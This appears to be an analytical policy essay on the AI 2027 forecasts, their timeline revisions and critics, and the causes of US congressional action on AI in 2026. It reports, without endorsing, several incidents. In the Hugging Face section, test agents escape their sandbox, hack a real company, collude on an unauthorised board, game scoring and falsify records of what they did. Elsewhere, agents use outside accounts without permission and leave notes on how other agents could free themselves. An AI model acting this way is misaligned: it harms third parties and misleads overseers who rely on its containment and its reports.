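| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's move in July 2025 came partly from correcting mistakes. A critic who blogs as titotal had examined the forecasting model behind the scenario, and the authors conceded that a graph they had shared did not represent the model's typical results. They also dropped one of their arguments for faster growth. Titotal's criticism was more damaging than anything Sacks or Trump wrote, because it dealt with the calculations.

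In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for doomsday. The AI Futures Project complained that the newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the median in the new one, the end of 2030. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, which is about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year.

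The authors are partly to blame for this confusion, since they should have expected readers to remember a year in the title. At the launch, Scott Alexander suggested treating the scenario as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", meaning roughly a one in five chance of things going that fast or faster. He explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the story centred on 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

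### The authors grade themselves

The scenario's numerical predictions can be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year in the scenario would take about 18 months (12 ÷ 0.65), so the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, delaying this by roughly another year.

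The grade depends heavily on how they average the results. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean pace of 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they preferred to average by category. They had good reasons for this choice, and it produced the less flattering number, though an outside grader would still be more convincing.

By April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the automated coder, AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was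 also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder from completing tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, to completing tasks that take one year.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2, so AI was adding an extra 1 to the programmers' normal speed. He expected this extra to double every five months, and an automated coder to correspond to an uplift of 20, or an extra of 19:

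- doublings needed: log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2
- time needed: 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months
- arrival: August 2026 + 21 months = May 2028

The forecast's inputs are disputed, and changing one of them can move the automated coder's arrival by a year and a half. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because the programmers who got the most out of AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, with everything else unchanged, puts the arrival in about May 2029. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would bring it forward to November 2027.

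The AI Futures Project team now estimates that events are moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also listed some predictions that had not come true. As far as the team knew, China had not merged its AI projects and started a crash programme to get chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were less secure than OpenBrain is at the same point in the scenario, since they could not reliably contain their own AI agents. The team also said its dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible. The forecasts are therefore somewhat harder to test, because a quiet year would not prove them wrong if governments had slowed the companies down.

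### The November revision

The dates moved again after METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report of 5 November 2026 found that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI itself.

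Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They think this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. (The multipliers in *AI 2027* count only progress in algorithms, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.7.) Unless companies deliberately slow down, all the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

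This reversal should make readers more worried about AI and less trusting of the model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance of a speedup this large by November at less than 4%. Its authors have looked for the mistake but have not reached firm conclusions.

They also relied more on METR's report than on any other source, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid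 Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

### Forecasters who disagree

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that bigger language models will not lead to AGI. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a more specific case against *AI 2027*, based on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google, which is messier than a benchmark. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the scenario predicts. Naam doesn't question the forecasters' honesty and calls many of their predictions stunningly accurate. He thinks they had to build models because they lacked data, and that they should now use the data.

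Naam uses very little information from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI. METR's report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right if Anthropic has moved ahead of its rivals. But METR's main measure is benchmark scores, which Naam thinks exaggerate what AI can do at work. Anthropic's staff also told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Records of real tasks from inside Anthropic, like those Naam uses from OpenAI, would do a lot to settle this.

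Other people who take the danger seriously put different odds on 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher is somewhat less likely than not to arrive that year, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months at the current pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, gave an early superhuman coder a significant chance from the start, but a smaller one than Kokotajlo's team did.

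Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in October that AI able to improve itself without human help was now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. He based this partly on a test of research judgement in which his company's Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by human experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. As NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) points out, the test covers designing experiments and reading the results, but not choosing which problem to work on, which may be the harder part of a researcher's job.

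Broad surveys of experts give much later dates. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers, whose combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. This is a serious objection to anyone who is sure of 2027. But a similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years closer in a single year. Neither survey reflects anything that happened after 2023.

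In December 2026 nobody could say that the dates in *AI 2027* were wrong, because its decisive events were still in the future. The claim that AGI will *probably* not arrive by the end of 2027 is still quite defensible. Sacks went much further when he treated the whole idea of rapid takeoff as refuted, although he also hedged, and the hedge was more sensible than his main claim.

The revisions seem to have mattered little in politics. No politician is known to have quoted them, whether to mock the forecasters when their dates slipped or to demand action when the dates moved earlier again. Sacks posted in the month Kokotajlo's median moved to the end of 2029, but he based his argument on how current models ranked. Trump, Johnson and Sanders made the statements quoted here two months before the November revision.

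### Do the warnings serve the companies?

In September 2026 Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. The underlying suspicion is reasonable, because a company that sells access to a closed model has much to gain if legislators come to fear free models, and a large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a small rival can't. Vance expressed the same suspicion with the phrase "Trojan Horse".

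Trump's argument conflicts with Sacks's. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, the companies can't be asking for them out of greed. Both men could be partly right if some rules help the leading companies and others hurt them, but then each rule has to be judged separately. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act fall on the largest developers, so these measures would be a poor way to crush small competitors.

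The charge fits Aschenbrenner, who has an investment fund, better than Kokotajlo, who has asked for openness and a cap on research computing. The companies' shareholders are unlikely to want either. One online critic read *AI 2027* as a business plan for OpenAI because in the slowdown ending the government takes computing power from OpenBrain's rivals and gives it to OpenBrain, but that ending is a forecast rather than a recommendation.

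Sacks's complaint about funding is weaker. He named Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as one of the backers of the "Doomer Industrial Complex". FTX collapsed in November 2022, before either text existed. Earlier donations may have helped build the field, but a forecast's funding doesn't show whether it is correct.

The companies' self-interest is a better reason to doubt their evidence than to doubt their warnings. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed. That speedup might attract investors for the same reason it frightened Lifland. Anthropic let METR draw its own conclusions but decided which evidence the public could see.

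### Would regulation hand China the lead?

Trump, Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, all based their case mainly on the race with China. Huang told Trump during the All-In call that the predictions of disaster were "inconsistent with ultimately America winning the AI race" (PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers*, 2026). That may explain why he dislikes the predictions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Huang also has a commercial interest in the race, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need.

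Their argument is strong against a pause by the United States alone. The AI Futures Project's August update put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones, so the United States would probably lose its lead if it paused for longer than that while China kept going at full speed. Trump claimed that Xi had promised to do nothing to stand in the way of AI. The day before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangers national security. But he feared that foreign powers would use it against China, and that fear could just as easily persuade Beijing to speed up.

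The argument is much weaker against most of the rules that Congress has considered. A company doesn't lose seven months by protecting whistleblowers or reporting an incident within a few days. Kahn (2026) replied to Sacks in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, pointing out that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Even PJ Media, a conservative site, thought it was unhelpful to call the warnings a hoax. It cited the Steamboat Act of 1852, which made steamboats safer after boiler explosions and fires killed thousands of people.

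Going fast could also help China directly. Lifland and his co-authors think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model too. A rule that made companies secure their models first would cause some delay but protect the lead that Trump wants to keep.

### Do the scenarios feed the race?

Some of the people most worried about AI fear that both texts make racing look necessary, which is almost the opposite of Sacks's complaint. Their charge is easiest to prove against "Situational Awareness", since Aschenbrenner says outright that the free world must win.

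It is less obvious with *AI 2027*, which was meant to show where a race leads. The same online critic who called it a business plan argued that its thriller plot of spies and military plans leaves a reader like Vance with one lesson, that China must not win the race. The critic also noted that only an American company builds an aligned AI in the story, which makes AI safety and beating China seem like the same goal. When asked about a pause, Vance went straight to the fear of Chinese domination, which fits this reading.

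Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in a footnote that they were not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the events would not happen, but their intentions don't control how people read the story. A stronger reply is that nearly everyone dies in the race ending even though the American company is ahead. A reader who concludes that America must simply go faster has missed the main point, though the authors could have made it clearer.

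China's crash programme doesn't seem to have happened, so anyone who used the scenario as a guide to Chinese policy would have overestimated how hard China was racing. One of Aschenbrenner's predictions has a similar problem. An independent grader who checked his main predictions in mid-2026 counted three on track and one clearly wrong, with the rest open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fall behind. If they stay close to the best models, locking down the labs protects a much smaller lead than Aschenbrenner expected.

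### Sanders's reply

Bernie Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026. Common Dreams reported that he told reporters that day he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel".

His reply is about the consequences of being wrong, so he doesn't have to show that disaster is likely. Like Chorev and Predd's case for assuming the worst, it works well for precautions that take little effort, such as incident reports.

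Sanders's own bill needs a stronger justification, because it would stop the training of every leading model. If the alarm turned out to be false, that would be very expensive, and some people would go without better medicines or cheaper services. Sanders needs to argue that the danger is fairly likely and fairly close, and that a ban would reduce it while China is free to continue. METR's report has strengthened his argument that the danger is close, but his answer on China still depends on an agreement that Trump has shown little interest in negotiating.

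## What else moved lawmakers?

At a hearing in May 2023, more than a year before "Situational Awareness" appeared, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman his own written warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal, who chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. At the same hearing, Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models.

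The subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio in July 2023. That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law that would require developers of the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent oversight body and would make companies liable for harm. The senators also wanted to limit exports of AI chips and models to China. Their 2025 testing bill, which raises the possibility of licensing, and Hawley's 2026 liability bill both continue this work, so we don't need either scenario to explain them.

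Governments had also begun to discuss catastrophic risk with one another. In November 2023, Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. There, the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries agreed in a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models.

A bipartisan Senate working group recommended in 2024 that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safe, but Congress did little about it, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (Scripps News). In the House, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte led a task force on AI. They later combined more than 20 proposals, many based on the task force's report, into one bill, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance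 American Leadership* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu went on to write the AI Kill Switch Act, and Obernolte the FRONTIER Act. Both men, like Hawley and Blumenthal, were working on AI policy before *AI 2027* came out.

### DeepSeek and the chip bills

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, ten weeks before *AI 2027*. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors doubted that good models needed so many chips. That same week, Hawley introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China. In February, Josh Gottheimer and a Republican colleague proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices.

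R1 made the race with China seem much closer, which helps explain why members of Congress talked about it so much at the June 2025 hearing. But R1 gave them no particular reason to worry about losing control of AI. Someone who had only followed the news about DeepSeek would probably have agreed with Aschenbrenner that America must stay ahead, and seen no reason for the slowdown Kokotajlo wants.

The alarm didn't determine American policy on chips either. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Export controls returned to the top of the agenda in November 2026 because of a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. Records released that month showed that the Commerce Department had approved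 nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May. As of 1 December, lawmakers were trying to add parts of several chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. If the location checks become law this way, the Nvidia scandal will explain it far better than Marsh's proposal for a chip registry.

### Money, campaigns and polls

The H200 decision shows what one company's lobbying could achieve. The effect of lobbying on AI safety bills is harder to measure because the companies want different things. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, carried by Hindustan Times, that OpenAI and others publicly welcomed rules but had at times privately warned against strict ones. Anthropic often broke with the rest of the industry to ask for more regulation. Industry political groups spent tens of millions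 of dollars on the elections, mostly in one-sided races, and their spending sometimes cancelled out.

Safety campaigners were active too. Before the bill was introduced, MacKenzie announced in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* that Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed it. In an open letter to Congress, Public Citizen (2026) warned that lawmakers had "a narrowing window" to act before a worse incident. But campaigners had been making such arguments for years, so their work better explains why sponsors had proposals ready than why interest suddenly rose in the summer of 2026.

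Polls show support for regulation, but the results depend heavily on the question. Common Dreams reported a June 2026 survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 63% of Americans would rather ban AI outright than leave it unregulated. Because the choice was between two extremes, the result shows how much people dislike having no rules, not how many want a ban. Nearly 80% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Rep. Ted Lieu's office cited a Johns Hopkins study in which nearly 80% wanted guardrails on AI in medical care and therapy, which has little to do with superintelligence.

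Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) quotes a November exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The pollsters combined the two subjects, so the figure includes people who were angry about a data centre near their home and had never thought about AGI. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These results give politicians a good reason to do something about AI, but they don't favour any of the twelve requests.

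### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research later found that more than 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to work out how the test scored them, and some falsified the records of what they had done.

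The agents were trying to do well on a test, not to take over as in *AI 2027*. But they had cooperated against their developer's wishes and tried to hide it, behaviour that most lawmakers could previously have encountered only in experiments and fiction. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests, with the first hack in April, and Meta reported that models had escaped its control too.

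The first letters treated the attack as a security failure. On 31 July, Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, who lead a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their only stated reasons, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), were the incident and the questions it raised. They wanted to know how the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and why the company had apparently failed to notice at the time.

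On 10 August, Greg Casar and 28 other House members sent Altman 23 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They cited the Hugging Face attack and two newer disclosures, including one from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose testers had seen agents use real outside accounts without permission. The same day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to ask for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. In that letter, they also cited the risk of AI putting millions of Americans out of work.

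Bernie Sanders also wrote that day, to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Sanders (2026) started with news that scientists had used AI to create new viruses, then discussed the hacks. He pointed out that leading researchers at the companies had called for a way to pause. He also quoted promises by all three companies to stop or delay development if the danger became too great, and argued that it now had. He quoted Bengio, who called the incidents a wake-up call, and the head of the CIA, who compared AI models to nuclear weapons. The letter doesn't mention either scenario.

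OpenAI's reply disappointed Casar (2026), who complained in a second letter on 2 September that the company had not released the logs and that the tests had continued after its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. The next day, state legislators who had written AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked tech companies to slow down. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) referred to agents that had cheated on tests and hacked real companies.

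### Coxon and the executives

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and other employees there publicly agreed.

Hawley and Blumenthal both wrote to Altman the next day. Blumenthal (2026), who didn't mention Coxon, was alarmed by new findings about the July incident, including nearly 20,000 posts that agents had left on an abandoned German website. He also objected that OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra despite admitting that the model was "less monitorable". He presented all this as proof that the country needed the testing and oversight in his 2025 bill.

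The main reason Hawley gave for his investigation was the attack, and he called it "reckless" of OpenAI to let the tests go on. But *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) also quotes him as promising to look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", and he cited that week's warnings from Anthropic's researchers. The attack had been public for almost eight weeks by then. Coxon's resignation probably helps to explain why Hawley included human extinction in a letter about hacking.

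Other members reacted to Coxon directly. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens, mostly Democrats, who called for urgent action within days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Nathaniel Moran, who co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". One senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

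Ted Cruz and David Sacks shared posts with questions about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision was his own. If he had coordinated with them, that would be evidence that an advocacy campaign had moved Congress, but it wouldn't show that either scenario had.

On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, with outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed that AI development should slow down, WLRN reported. Politicians who wanted regulation could now cite the companies' own leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said the next day that Congress should act to slow development, "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". Senator Ruben Gallego said that Dr. Frankenstein was asking for help because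 the monster was escaping. Both remarks appear in *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva.

CNBC also mentions a letter from Sam Liccardo and other House Democrats, who demanded that the House stay in session until it passed safeguards. They wrote it on Friday, so Amodei's essay can't have prompted it. Ten members from both parties pressed their leaders in a letter on 16 September, again relying on the attack, which they treated as a warning shot. Don Beyer, who organised that letter, added in his own post that leaders and researchers at the companies were increasingly worried, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

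This activity produced more letters than laws. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) noted that most AI bills had not reached a vote in committee, and described Hawley's investigation as a mild concession to growing opposition to the industry. Witnesses including Kokotajlo testified at his hearing three weeks later, but it changed no rules.

### What the dates show

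Three questions help separate these causes: what reason lawmakers gave, what had happened in the weeks before, and whether the idea existed before June 2024, when the earlier of the two scenarios came out.

| Activity | Reason given | Shortly before | Older than both scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip bills, early 2025 | China's access to American AI | DeepSeek's R1 | Yes; chip export controls date from 2022 |
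| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Disclosure of the attack | Yes; California's SB 1047 required a shutdown capability |
| Letters to OpenAI, August 2026 | The attack and similar incidents | Disclosures by the companies | Yes; ordinary oversight |
| Calls for a pause, August–September 2026 | Hacks, experts' warnings, companies' promises | The same events | Yes; open letter of March 2023 |
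| Select committee on AI, September–November 2026 | AI affects many committees' work | The attack, Coxon's post, the elections | In part; earlier working group and task force |
| Audits of AI that builds AI, November 2026 | None reported | METR's report on Anthropic | Unclear |

The AI Kill Switch Act shows why the reason lawmakers give for a bill isn't enough to explain it. When Lieu and Moran announced the bill on 23 July, they cited the intrusion disclosed by Hugging Face. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before that disclosure (Virtualization Review, 2026), so they must have had an earlier reason for writing it. In an August interview posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu said more precisely that the hacks were adding urgency to the bill.

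Lawmakers tend to cite whatever will persuade people that week, so their silence about *AI 2027* doesn't prove that it had no effect on them, and citing the Hugging Face attack doesn't prove that it gave them the idea. But the ideas in the first four rows are older than both texts, so the scenarios could at most have made these ideas more popular or affected their timing.

The last two rows are more interesting. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Lieu and Bill Foster discussed a House select committee with Jeffries in the week before Coxon resigned. Gallego proposed one for the Senate. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that in November Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee because "AI covers so many different areas". This is almost exactly Marsh's argument, but it is an obvious one, and members who had watched the earlier working group achieve little had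 their own reasons to want something stronger. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong also supported a select committee, because it would save other committees' staff from having to study AI at length.

The prospects for a joint committee are uncertain. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", and some incoming Democratic chairs were lobbying to protect their jurisdictions. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee.

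Meanwhile, Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. That version is much closer to Kokotajlo's request for openness about AI research than the bill Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. METR's November report on Anthropic would be reason enough for the new requirements, but nobody has reported where Trahan got them.

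### Did the scenarios supply a frame?

Even so, the scenarios might have shaped how people understood the attack. A congressional aide who had never heard of *AI 2027* might have read the news on 21 July and seen a badly secured test. Another, who had read the scenario a year earlier, might have remembered Agent-4, which secretly worked against its developer and wanted to shape its successor. Both could have drafted letters that cited only the attack, but the second aide would have asked very different questions.

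Some of the questions in Casar's first letter would fit the second aide's account. He and his colleagues asked whether any model had tried to undermine OpenAI's control over future models. They also asked which of the company's systems would let a model influence the training or safety testing of a later one, and whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself. Ogles and Ramirez had asked nothing similar ten days earlier.

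There are simpler explanations for the difference. Casar's group cited Reuters as reporting that an agent had left notes on how other agents could free themselves, which could easily have prompted the question about future models. OpenAI had also made automated research a public goal. Ramirez signed Casar's letter too, so the two letters may differ because of who drafted them or what had come out in the meantime, rather than because the signers saw AI differently. Kokotajlo connected the attack to his forecast in the Senate on 30 September, too late to have influenced any of these letters.

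*AI 2027* could also have influenced Congress indirectly, by making some AI researchers more worried or more willing to speak. But Kokotajlo came from OpenAI, and many of his colleagues there and at Anthropic shared his fears before he wrote the scenario. There is no record that the scenario had any part in Coxon's decision.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the offices. A briefing note from before 16 July 2026 that used *AI 2027* to explain the risks of automated research would be strong evidence, especially if the same aide later drafted questions about the attack. An early draft that credited those questions to Reuters, METR or OpenAI's own publications would count against the idea. Researchers could also check whether offices briefed by the AI Futures Project were more likely than others to ask about future models after the attack. They would need to allow for selection,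 since an office already worried about superintelligence is more likely to accept such a briefing. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so for now researchers would have to rely mostly on what current and former staff are willing to tell them.
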